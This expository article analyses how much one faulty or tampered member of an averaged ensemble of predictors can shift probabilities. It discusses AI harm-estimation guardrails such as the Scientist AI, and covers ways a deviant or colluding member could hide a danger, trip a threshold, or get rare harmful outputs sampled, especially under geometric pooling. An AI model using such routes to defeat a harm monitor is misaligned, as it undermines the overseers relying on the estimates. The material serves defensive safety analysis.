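# How far one member of an averaged ensemble can move its predictions, and when that limit fails to protect

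## Averaged predictions and the worry about one bad member

A probabilistic predictor is a system that takes a question and returns probabilities for the possible answers. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each event, meaning anything that can turn out true or false, such as "this patient has pneumonia" or "this action causes harm". An ensemble is a group of predictors, called its members, that answer the same question, with a rule for combining their answers. The simplest rule is a weighted average. Each member has a fixed share of the total, called its weight, and the weights sum to one. The combined prediction is called a mixture, and its probability for an event is the sum of each member's probability times its weight.

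In a mixture, a faulty or hostile member with weight w cannot change the probability of any event by more than w, whatever it outputs. In an ensemble of 100 equally weighted members, that limit is one percentage point. How much protection this gives depends on how the probability is used, and in some uses it gives very little.

One example will serve throughout. An AI system proposes an action, say running a maintenance script on a hospital's servers, and 100 models each estimate the probability that the action causes harm. Every model has weight 1/100. The estimates of 99 of them average out at 2%. The remaining model is a deviant member, whose predictions may be arbitrarily wrong or may be the very ones that push events in some direction. Write q for the average of the other 99, r for the deviant member's prediction and p for the mixture. Then

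p = (1 − w)q + wr.

With w = 0.01 and q = 0.02, a deviant estimate of 0 gives a mixture of 1.98%, and a deviant estimate of 100% gives 2.98%. The average of the other 99 models' estimates, q, is usually called the honest average, although those models may be badly mistaken too.

### Why models that fit the same data disagree

Models with the same training data and the same test results can still give quite different estimates. If 100 such models nearly agreed, a deviant would be easy to spot, and there would be little point in keeping the other 99. The common name for the reason they differ, underspecification, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source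 as the training set but kept back for testing. It is like a system with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions satisfy every equation and nothing in the equations picks one. In machine learning, some arbitrary detail determines which predictor the pipeline returns, such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguished underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data contain a misleading cue that any well-fitting model will use. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. A cue like that would mislead all 100 models in the same way. With underspecification, the models' predictions differ from one another on questions that the held-out data never tested. The team found underspecification in every application they examined,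 from computer vision to predictions from health records.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 classifiers on five kinds of medical image, in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Accuracy within a set varied by as much as 16%, yet a statistical test could distinguish only two models from the best in their set. The choice of model mattered more for individual patients. The diagnosis depended on the starting values in 1.2% of cases for blood-cell images with one network design, and in 50% of cases for breast ultrasounds with another. A case counts if even one of the 50 models disagrees with the rest, so the 50% figure does not mean that the models were evenly split.

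For some images, all 50 models gave the same wrong diagnosis. This less striking result matters at least as much for averaging, because averaging cannot correct an error that every member shares.

The closest published work on the harm question is probably in content moderation. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to label text as toxic or acceptable, and the labels for about 30% of their samples could change with the seed. The models sometimes disagreed even about texts on which human annotators were unanimous. These models were small by current standards, so the 30% figure should not be assumed to apply to newer ones. It is also unclear whether larger networks disagree less. When Lockfisch and colleagues moved to a higher-capacity network, disagreement fell on the datasets where accuracy clearly improved and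 hardly changed on the others.

More data of the same kind may not settle which theory is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two theories that differ only in what the word "harm" in the data stands for. In one theory it means that harm occurred, and in the other that somebody recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict every observation equally well, so the odds between them don't change. Their predictions first differ when someone tampers with the records, which is when a correct answer would be most useful.

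### Why one member might be worse than noisy

The scatter between seeds is roughly noise, and averaging cancels much of it. Errors that all lean one way are a more serious problem. For example, a model that had settled on the "recorded harm" theory would underestimate harm whenever an action involved tampering with the records, even if nobody had intended it to.

A member might also steer outcomes, because people act on predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses how a system that only answers questions could still acquire this kind of influence. One route is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A widely believed forecast of a bank run can start the run, and a forecast of calm can keep depositors from withdrawing their money, so either forecast may prove accurate once it is public. Scoring forecasts for accuracy then gives no reason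 to prefer one over the other, and whatever process selects the forecast also determines whether the run happens.

A second route is through the hypotheses themselves. A hypothesis might explain all the data and also contain something that works like a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues think this unlikely because they assume a prior (the plausibility of a hypothesis before any data come in) that halves with each extra bit of description. Ten bits of hidden instructions would then cut a hypothesis's prior by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and an elaborate scheme would need many more than ten bits. This argument has some force, but less than it first appears to, because the discount applies separately to each of the 1,024 possible ten-bit additions, and the risk depends on the combined weight of all the harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues ask for more research on this threat.

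An attacker who altered one model would also produce a deviant member. Because r can be any prediction, the formula above covers all of these cases, and nobody needs to know which one occurred.

### The committee and the Scientist AI

An example from the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues illustrates the case for averaging. A committee of wise people hold theories that all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Each member states a probability that some action will cause harm, and averaging those probabilities gives each member an equal vote. If most members agree with the correct one, the vote comes out right.

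The paper's concern is that the correct member may be in the minority. Suppose, in the running example, that 99 models give 2% and the one model with the correct theory gives 90%. The average is 2.88%, so averaging suppresses the only useful estimate just as it would suppress a bad one. The paper's remedy is to use the most pessimistic member that is still plausible, but this allows a single wrong but plausible member to cause false alarms.

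Members also seldom deserve equal weight. In a Bayesian average, a theory's weight is its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it gave to the data that actually arrived. Two theories start level, for instance; one gave 80% to what then happened and the other 40%; their weights become 2/3 and 1/3. Averaging the theories' predictions with such weights gives the posterior predictive,

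P(y | x, D) = Σ P(τ | D) · P(y | x, τ, D),

where D is the data, x the situation, y the event in question, and the sum runs over all theories τ. It is an ensemble whose members are theories.

This average is the target of the Scientist AI, a research programme led by Yoshua Bengio and now developed by his nonprofit, LawZero. The aim is a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It could help scientists, or act as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated risk of harm is too high. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that averaging helps avoid overconfidence. If two explanations fit the data equally well but only one implies that an action is dangerous, ordinary training may settle on either, and the resulting model is confident without good reason. If the explanations put the risk at 80% and at zero, the average is 40%, which is high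 enough that most people would not take the action.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest version of the plan, which is to train a network, the Predictor, to approximate the Bayesian posterior. The paper calls the Predictor honest if its outputs are "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". An honest Predictor's answers depend on the prior, the model class and the data, not on what the answers might cause, but they can still be wrong. The safety argument concerns harms that would require many coordinated underestimates of risk across separate questions. The paper argues that Predictors with this pattern should be very rare, and that training that never rewards a prediction for its consequences does not favour them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that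 rests on assumptions, with no absolute guarantee.

Unlike the 100 models, the Predictor is a single network that approximates an average over hypotheses, so it has no separate members whose weights an auditor could read. A bad hypothesis in the exact average can move a prediction by at most its posterior weight, w. But a network that computes the average wrongly has, in effect, a weight of one, so the limit gives no protection. Bengio and colleagues address this second danger in their 2026 argument, which covers a single Predictor and leaves deployments in which several interact to future work.

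### Reporting a probability and sampling an output

So far, a person has read the mixture's prediction and made the decision. The hospital's administrator sees 2.98% instead of the honest members' average of 2%, because the deviant member has a weight of one-hundredth in every report.

Software can also use a mixture to generate something, by drawing an output at random according to the mixture's probabilities. Language models are built to do this. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) describes them as distributions over strings, that is, over pieces of text. Suppose the 100 models write the maintenance script themselves. Ninety-nine of them never write a script that wipes the backups, and the deviant member always does. The mixture gives such a script a probability of 1%. Drawing one whole script from the mixture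 amounts to picking one of the 100 models at random and using its script unchanged. About one script in a hundred is therefore entirely the deviant member's work, and the rest are unaffected by it. Over 10,000 independent requests, about 100 scripts would wipe the backups.

The limit of w holds in both uses. It caps the error in a reported number, and it caps how often something goes wrong in sampling, but not how bad the result can be.

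Honest language models also differ from one another, more on some words than on others. Fehlauer and colleagues compared runs of the same models trained with five random seeds, at sizes up to 410 million parameters. On frequent tokens (words and word fragments), the runs ended up fairly close. On infrequent tokens, they ended further apart than at their random start. During one stretch of training, all the runs got steadily better at predicting text while becoming less alike. Later in training, runs of larger models converged again more than runs of smaller ones did, so the pattern may be weaker in today's models, which are far larger than any in the experiment. If it persists, a deviant member's odd preferences would be hardest to notice among rare words, where the honest members disagree anyway.

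### Measuring how far apart two predictions are

Fehlauer and colleagues measured disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. The limit on a member's influence applies to differences between probabilities, so it requires a different measure, total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no possible outcome.

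The running example can be split into three outcomes: no harm, minor harm and severe harm. The honest average gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, while the deviant member gives 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. An event is one or more of these outcomes, which leaves six events to compare after excluding the event that contains all three, since every distribution gives it probability 1.

| Event | Honest average | Deviant member | Difference |
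|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Minor harm | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Severe harm | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| No harm or minor harm | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| No harm or severe harm | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Minor or severe harm | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The total variation distance is the largest difference, 0.28. You can also get it by adding the differences for the single outcomes and halving the sum, (0.28 + 0.09 + 0.19) / 2. With more than three outcomes, the largest difference may occur only for a combination of outcomes, which is why the definition is stated in terms of events.

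Mixing the honest average, with weight 0.99, and the deviant member's distribution, with weight 0.01, gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.9772, 0.0109 and 0.0119. The mixture's distance from the honest average is 0.0028, a hundredth of the deviant member's distance of 0.28. If the deviant member had put all its probability on severe harm, its distance would have been 0.99, and the mixture would have moved by 0.0099.

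## The bound: how far a member of weight w can move a probability

In the three-outcome example, the deviant member was 0.28 away from the honest average and the mixture was 0.0028 away, exactly w times as far. This is true in general, and the proof takes three lines. For any event A, the mixture's probability is

p(A) = (1 − w)q(A) + w r(A).

Subtract q(A) from both sides:

p(A) − q(A) = (1 − w)q(A) + w r(A) − q(A).

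Since (1 − w)q(A) is the same as q(A) − w q(A), the two plain copies of q(A) cancel, which leaves

p(A) − q(A) = w(r(A) − q(A)).

The mixture therefore moves a fraction w of the way from the honest average towards the deviant member's prediction. Both r(A) and q(A) lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1 and the mixture moves by at most w. The proof depends on the average being arithmetic, so it does not cover a geometric average, which multiplies the members' probabilities.

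The same w appears whichever event A is. So the event on which r and q differ most is also the one on which p and q differ most, and the total variation distances obey

TV(p, q) = w · TV(r, q) ≤ w.

The distance reaches w only if TV(r, q) = 1, which means that the deviant member puts all its probability on outcomes to which the honest average gives zero probability. The backup-wiping script was such a case. For a single event, the probability moves by exactly w only if it is 0 under the honest average and 1 under the deviant member, or the reverse. Language models usually give every token at least a tiny probability, so reaching w exactly should be uncommon, but a deviant model can come so close that the difference does not matter in practice.

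### The same bound from a random draw

A second proof, useful when a system samples outputs, compares two copies of the hospital's script-writing system. Both copies use the same random draw to pick a member, and the draw picks the deviant member with probability w. When it picks an honest member, both copies output the same script from that member. When it picks the deviant member, the first copy outputs that member's script, while the second outputs a script from an honest member chosen by a second draw.

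The first copy's scripts follow the mixture p, and the second copy's follow the honest average q because an honest member writes all of them. The two copies can differ only when the first draw picks the deviant member, which happens with probability w. If an event A is true of the first script and false of the second, the scripts must differ, so p(A) can exceed q(A) by at most w. Swapping the two copies shows that q(A) can also exceed p(A) by at most w.

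A procedure that produces two random outputs together while each keeps its own distribution is called a coupling. University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025), on learning from corrupted data, proves that the total variation distance is the smallest probability of a mismatch that any coupling can achieve. The coupling above allows a mismatch every time the draw picks the deviant member, which is slightly more often than necessary. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains that in the best possible coupling, the probability that both copies produce a given outcome is the smaller of that outcome's two probabilities. For the three harm outcomes, the smaller values are 0.70, 0.01 and 0.01, so the deviant member and the honest average can agree 72% of the time and differ 28% of the time. Multiplying that 28% by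 the 1% chance of drawing the deviant member gives 0.0028 again.

The coupling covers all events at once, while the subtraction proof treats them one at a time. In at least 99% of runs, the output is exactly what the honest members would have produced, however long or complicated it is.

### Raising a probability and lowering it

The deviant member's only choice, for a given event, is a number r(A) between 0 and 1. Putting in the two extremes gives the full range of the mixture:

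- lowest value: (1 − w)q(A)
- highest value: (1 − w)q(A) + w

*A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (Caprio, Sale and colleagues, 2023) gives the same two limits and cites 1990 work by Wasserman and Kadane. The width of the range is always w, but q(A) is rarely in the middle of it. With w = 0.01, a common event and a rare one compare as follows.

| Honest average q(A) | Lowest mixture | Highest mixture | Lowest divided by q(A) | Highest divided by q(A) |
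|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000099 | 0.01000099 | 0.99 | about 10,001 |

For the event at 0.5, the deviant member can move the probability by half a percentage point either way. For the one-in-a-million event, it can subtract only one hundred-millionth but can add almost a percentage point, which multiplies the predicted probability by about ten thousand.

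Both rows satisfy the additive bound, which limits the difference between two probabilities. A ratio bound, which limits how many times larger one probability may be than another, holds here in only one direction. The mixture's probability for A is always at least 1 − w times the honest average q(A), but it can be as much as (1 − w) + w/q(A) times q(A), and that factor grows without limit as q(A) shrinks. The increase becomes substantial once q(A) is about as small as w, where the deviant member can nearly double the probability.

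The bound mostly protects an administrator who reads harm estimates. If the honest members average 50%, the mixture cannot be below 49.5%, so one deviant member cannot hide a danger to which the others give a high probability. It can more easily cause a false alarm by raising a low estimate. In a system that samples scripts, raising a low probability is what does harm, because a script that the honest members would write once in a million times can appear once in a hundred.

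The small probability is just as vulnerable when the question asks whether an event is "safe" instead of "harmful". If the honest average for "no harm" is 0.999999, the deviant member can lower it to 0.98999901. That is a fall of only 1%, but it raises the probability of harm about ten-thousandfold.

The floor of (1 − w)q(A) turns out to be the only restriction on the deviant member. To see this, take any proposed mixture p and solve the formula for r:

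r = (p − (1 − w)q) / w.

The resulting numbers always add up to one, so they form a probability distribution exactly when none is negative. This means every outcome must keep at least 1 − w times its honest probability. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) prove this equivalence in a more general setting in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*.

The additive bound on its own overstates what a deviant member can do. Suppose the honest average gives no harm, minor harm and severe harm probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The additive bound allows a member of weight 0.01 to change these to 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, because the total variation distance is 0.01. But no member of that weight could do this, because halving the probability of minor harm would require it to give that outcome a probability of −0.49.

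### Removing a member or replacing it

Everything so far compares the mixture with q, the average of the other members. That comparison suits an operator who wants to know what the ensemble would have predicted without the deviant member. An operator whose ensemble was attacked may instead want to know what it would have predicted if the attacker had never altered that member.

Write h for the prediction that the member would have made when honest. The intact ensemble would then have given p₀ = (1 − w)q + wh, and subtracting it from the actual mixture gives

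p(A) − p₀(A) = w(r(A) − h(A)).

The other members' contributions cancel, so the difference is again at most w. It reaches w when r and h are at opposite extremes.

The floor does not hold relative to the intact ensemble's estimate, however. In the earlier case of the lone correct model, the intact ensemble gives 2.88%. If an attacker makes that model output zero, the mixture falls to 1.98%. In relative terms, this is 1% below the other 99 models' average of 2%, but 31% below the intact ensemble's estimate. The difference is much larger for rarer events. If the other 99 models give one in a million and the correct model gives 90%, the attack lowers the estimate from about 0.9% to about one in a million, a factor of roughly 9,000. The additive bound still holds, since the drop is under one percentage point.

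Replacing a member deletes an honest prediction and adds a deviant one. Chen and colleagues treat these operations separately when they compare three sets of distributions. Adding mass limits the ratio by which a probability can fall, but not the ratio by which it can rise. When a member of weight w is deleted and the operator rescales the rest, no probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/(1 − w), but one that depended mainly on that member may almost vanish. A limit on total variation distance covers both operations together, so it fits replacement better than the one-sided floor does.

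Work on corrupted datasets uses the same distinction. University of Washington lecture notes describe a strong adversary, who can inspect the data and change a fraction of the points, and a weaker one, who can only add points to a clean sample. The strong adversary can also discard the most informative honest points, just as the attacker above silenced the one correct model.

The right comparison depends on where the deviant member came from. Removal is the natural choice for a bad hypothesis in a Bayesian average, because there is no uncorrupted version to restore. For a trained model that someone has tampered with, I think replacement is more relevant, though it gives weaker reassurance about hidden dangers.

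### Several deviant members

If several members are deviant, their weights add. Suppose k of them have weights w₁ to w_k, with total W, and make predictions r₁ to r_k. The mixture is

p = (1 − W)q + w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k,

where q is now the average of the members that remain honest. Dividing the deviant part by W gives a weighted average of the deviant predictions, r̄, which is itself a probability distribution. The formula becomes p = (1 − W)q + W r̄, and both proofs go through with W in place of w.

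Deviant members who collude still can't move a probability by more than the sum of their weights. To move the probability of a single event as far as possible, they should all output 0 or all output 1, which takes no communication if they share the same aim. Five deviant models out of 100 equally weighted ones can move a probability by at most five percentage points, which is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 5%.

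The harder problem is knowing W. A hundred models fine-tuned from one compromised base model may all have the same defect, in which case W is 1 and the bound no longer limits how far the probability can move. Uncompromised members can share errors too, as the 50 medical-image models of Lockfisch and colleagues sometimes did.

### Expected values

Many decisions depend on an expected quantity, such as hours of downtime, instead of the probability of one event. Let f be the quantity, with a smallest possible value m and a largest possible value M. An expectation is a probability-weighted sum, so the same subtraction works:

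E_p[f] − E_q[f] = w(E_r[f] − E_q[f]).

Both expectations on the right lie between m and M, so the deviant member can change the expected value by at most w(M − m).

If the maintenance script can cause between 0 and 48 hours of downtime, a member of weight 0.01 can change the expected downtime by at most 0.48 hours, about 29 minutes. If the honest average is one hour, a deviant member that predicts no downtime lowers the mixture to 0.99 hours, and one that predicts 48 hours raises it to 1.47. As before, the member can raise the average more than it can lower it, because the honest average is close to the bottom of the range.

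The upper figure is an instance of a formula that Chen and colleagues prove for the worst-case expectation, (1 − w)E_q[f] + w · max f. The deviant member does the most damage by putting all its probability on the worst outcome. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains this geometrically. Every mixture that a deviant member can produce is a blend of a few extreme mixtures, each produced when the member puts all its probability on a single outcome. With three harm outcomes, checking the three extremes is enough to find the worst expected value.

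If the quantity has no upper limit, the deviant member can shift its predicted mean by any amount. An example in the University of Washington notes shows that the shift can be large even when the variance is modest. For instance, suppose the honest average puts all its probability on 0, and a member of weight w = 0.01 puts all its probability on 10. The mixture's mean is then 0.1, ten times w, although its variance is only 0.99 and its total variation distance from the honest average is 0.01.

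Chen and colleagues handle unlimited losses by learning from data a bounded region that holds most of the probability. They let the contamination act only inside that region and control the remainder with a separate assumption. This restores a finite worst case, but only by restricting the adversary. More crudely, the operator of an ensemble can cap the quantity before averaging, so that any downtime over 48 hours counts as 48. The bound then holds for the capped quantity but gives no information about how far downtime might exceed 48 hours.

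### One sample, or the probability itself

The bound of w also applies to every later event that follows when a server runs the script, such as whether a backup survives or a clinic opens the next morning, provided that the mixture affects these events only through one sampled script.

Let B be some later event, and let k(x) be the probability of B given that the sampled script is x. The overall probability of B is the expected value of k. Since k lies between 0 and 1, its range is at most 1, so by the bound on expectations, the deviant member can change the probability of B by at most w. The process that turns scripts into consequences can be random and arbitrarily complicated. It can include other AI systems, as long as the deviant member can influence them only through the script.

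Information theorists call this general fact the data-processing inequality. Processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the distance between them. Polyanskiy and Wu, in *Dobrushin curve*, state it for a family of distances that includes total variation. Noise can also shrink the distance, and *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) examines this in detail. For example, if a technician discards half the scripts at random, the chance that the deviant member's script wipes the backups falls from 1% to 0.5%.

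The guarantee is for one sample. Feng and colleagues calculate that if each pair of independent draws differs with probability d, at least one of n pairs differs with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, which is at most nd. With w = 0.01, the chance that at least one of 100 independent requests produces a script that wipes the backups is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A procedure that receives the probability itself has no such guarantee. Suppose software blocks the script whenever the mixture's estimate of harm is above 2.5%. If the deviant member raises the estimate from the honest average of 2% to 2.98%, this shift of less than one percentage point changes the chance of blocking from 0 to 1.

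This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality. The software's input is 2% in one case and 2.98% in the other. These inputs are each a distribution with all its mass on one number, and the numbers differ, so the total variation distance between them is already 1 before the software runs. Taking many samples gradually approaches the same situation, because a procedure with enough samples can estimate the probability and act on the estimate.

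### Origins in robust statistics and group decisions

The mixture formula is much older than ensembles of neural networks. The statistician Peter Huber used it in 1964 to study measurements that contain errors. Most of the measurements follow a normal distribution Φ, but a known fraction ε are gross errors that follow an unknown distribution H. The distribution of a measurement is then

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

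which is the mixture with ε as the weight, Φ as the honest average and H as the deviant member. Statisticians now call this Huber's contamination model. Huber wanted to estimate the centre of the measurements, a task at which the ordinary mean can fail badly after seemingly mild contamination. His solution was a family of estimators between the mean and the median, which limit the pull of extreme values. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, regards this as the founding work of a theory of how stable statistical procedures are.

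Huber also considered a model in which F(t) and Φ(t), the probabilities of a measurement no larger than t, may differ by at most ε for every t. This bound is additive and applies in both directions, but only to events of that form. Unlike Huber's statistician, who cannot tell which measurements are errors, the operator of an ensemble can read each member's prediction separately and chooses the weights.

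The averaging rule comes from a problem Mervyn Stone considered in 1961, in which a group must make one decision together. Its members agree on how good each result would be but disagree about the probabilities. Under Stone's rule, which he called the Opinion Pool, the group assigns weights to its members, averages their probability distributions, and takes the decision with the highest expected value under that average. Later literature, including the review *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, calls the average a linear opinion pool.

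Stone presented his rule as an alternative to Leonard Savage's, which picks the decision that minimizes the largest shortfall by any member's probabilities. Savage had remarked that his rule was undemocratic, because it considers which opinions exist in the group but not how many people hold each. With 99 members at 2% and one at 90%, the lone member counts for as much as the other 99 together. Savage's rule has no counterpart to the bound of w, because the lone member's influence doesn't depend on its 1/100 share of the group.

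Stone asked when the pooled decision would do at least as well, under the true probabilities, as the worst decision a member would have made alone, though he was not concerned with hostile members. Even for that modest guarantee, he needed extra conditions, either on the probabilities in a group of two or on the available decisions and their values.

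## What the averaging must satisfy for the bound to hold

Stone's rule averages probabilities arithmetically, with weights that the group fixes in advance, and both proofs of the bound rely on this. A real ensemble can depart from it in four ways. It may combine its members by another formula, or contain several members with the same fault. It may use a small committee in which a deviant member has more weight than in the full population. Or its operator may replace the average with a network trained to imitate it.

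### Geometric averages and the veto

The main alternative to the arithmetic average is the geometric, or logarithmic, pool, one of the rules statisticians were already debating when Genest and Zidek (1986) surveyed the field in *Combining Probability Distributions*. For each outcome, it raises every member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities across outcomes sum to one. For a yes-or-no question, the calculation is easier with odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The pooled odds are the product of the members' odds, each raised to the power of that member's weight.

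Suppose that 99 models give an event a probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9. A deviant member of weight 0.01 gives odds of 10⁻³⁰⁰, a number that ordinary double-precision arithmetic can store. The pooled odds are then

9^0.99 × (10⁻³⁰⁰)^0.01 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻³,

a probability of about 0.009. The arithmetic average would have been 0.891. If the deviant member outputs exactly zero, the pooled probability is zero too, whatever the others think. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect, and counts the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of arithmetic averaging. For an administrator worried about one bad member, it is an advantage. If the event is harm, a geometric pool lets a single model hide a danger that 99 others put at 90%, so the floor of (1 − w)q(A) has gone.

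The weight still reduces the deviant member's influence. At w = 0.01, that member has to lower its own odds by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ to lower the pooled odds by a factor of ten. An operator can therefore limit the damage by restricting how extreme an estimate can be. If the software raises any estimate below one in a million to that value, the pooled probability in the example falls only to about 0.885, a shift of 1.5 percentage points, which is still more than w.

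When the ensemble writes scripts, a veto gives the deviant member almost full control. If that member puts all its probability on one script, the product is zero for every other script. The pool then outputs the deviant's choice with certainty, provided that every other model gives that script some probability above zero, as language models usually do. If two members put all their probability on different scripts, every product is zero and the pool is undefined.

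A programmer can easily build a geometric pool by accident, because its code may differ from that of an arithmetic pool by a single line. A neural network computes scores called logits and then converts them into probabilities. Averaging the logits of several networks gives the geometric pool, while averaging their probabilities gives the arithmetic one.

There are also good reasons to choose geometric pooling deliberately. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, describe two experts forecasting three outcomes. One has strong evidence against the first outcome and gives probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The other has equally strong evidence against the second and gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Together they have nearly ruled out everything except the third outcome. The geometric pool gives it 94.6%, while the arithmetic average leaves it at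 49.98%. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), geometric pooling typically beats arithmetic averaging on real-world data, perhaps because it gives low probabilities more influence.

That only makes sense if the people who state low probabilities are usually right. Neyman and Roughgarden show that no algorithm can guarantee learning good weights from experience when an adversary controls both the forecasts and the outcomes, because one extremely low forecast for something that then happens causes a loss too large to recover from. They therefore assume calibrated experts, for whom events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Their result survives some miscalibration, as long as no expert understates a probability by more than a constant factor, but a deviant member can understate it by any factor.

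Geometric pooling also has a defect that can appear even when no member is deviant. Suppose two equally weighted models both put the total risk of harm at 10%. The first splits it into 9% minor and 1% severe, and the second does the reverse. The geometric means are 0.90 for no harm and 0.03 for each kind of harm, which rescale to 93.75%, 3.125% and 3.125%. The pooled risk of harm is therefore 6.25%, below the 10% that both models assigned. If the only options had been "harm" and "no harm", the pooled risk would have been 10%.

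This can't happen with an arithmetic average, and in a sense only the arithmetic average is safe from it. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review a theorem from the early 1980s. For questions with at least three possible outcomes, weighted arithmetic averages are the only rules under which a unanimous group keeps its shared opinion and the pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List still think that arithmetic averaging is justified only as a fair procedure, and that other rules make better use of the members' information. Limiting the damage from a bad member is a separate reason to choose arithmetic averaging, though it may be less accurate when every member is honest.

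### Members that share a fault

The weight in the bound is the total weight W of all members with the fault. Studies of ordinary mistakes suggest that choosing models from different companies does less to keep W small than one would expect.

The largest of them by number of models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models answering 14,042 from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced 12.7% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. An operator who chooses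 the best models available is therefore also choosing models that tend to make the same mistakes.

On the second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator who put both in an ensemble would have counted them as separate members.

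Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their measure uses the models' full probabilities and subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of this increase.

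Some wrong answers are tempting enough that models choose them without being similar in any deeper way, so a measure that treats all wrong answers as equally likely will overstate the models' similarity. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated for each pair among 38 models how strongly a question's wrong answers attracted the other 36. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how different two models' writing was by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their texts together. Shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different ones, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved it but didn't remove it. The reason models agree on a wrong answer makes no difference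 to the average.

Pairwise statistics can also miss the most important case, in which all the models are wrong together. Suppose two ensembles each have three models, each model is wrong half the time, and any two models in the same ensemble err independently. The two ensembles then have the same pairwise error statistics. But if the number of wrong models is always odd in the first and always even in the second, with the four possible patterns equally likely in each, all three models are wrong together a quarter of the time in the first and never in the second.

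In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) looked for this effect in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and a few mistakes in the answer key would also produce such cases. But on any problem where all 67 models are wrong, neither voting nor a rule for choosing among them can give the right answer.

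In practice, adding models can help very little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but voting provides no way to tell which one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates of unknown quantities. Combining them would have reduced independent errors by a factor of 3.87, the square root of 15, but the measured factor was 1.00, which means no improvement.

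There is less evidence on probability forecasts, which are closest to the hospital's harm estimates. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This correlation is hard to interpret because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The study's more informative result is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so their average would overestimate it by 11. These models are also well behind current ones.

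None of these studies looked for tampering or deliberate steering, so they don't supply a value for W. Shared honest errors don't violate the bound either, because it only compares the mixture with the honest average. But the studies are evidence against treating each model as a separate source of risk. If similar training leads models from different companies to the same wrong answer about Colombian law, it might also lead them to the same wrong theory of harm, such as "recorded harm".

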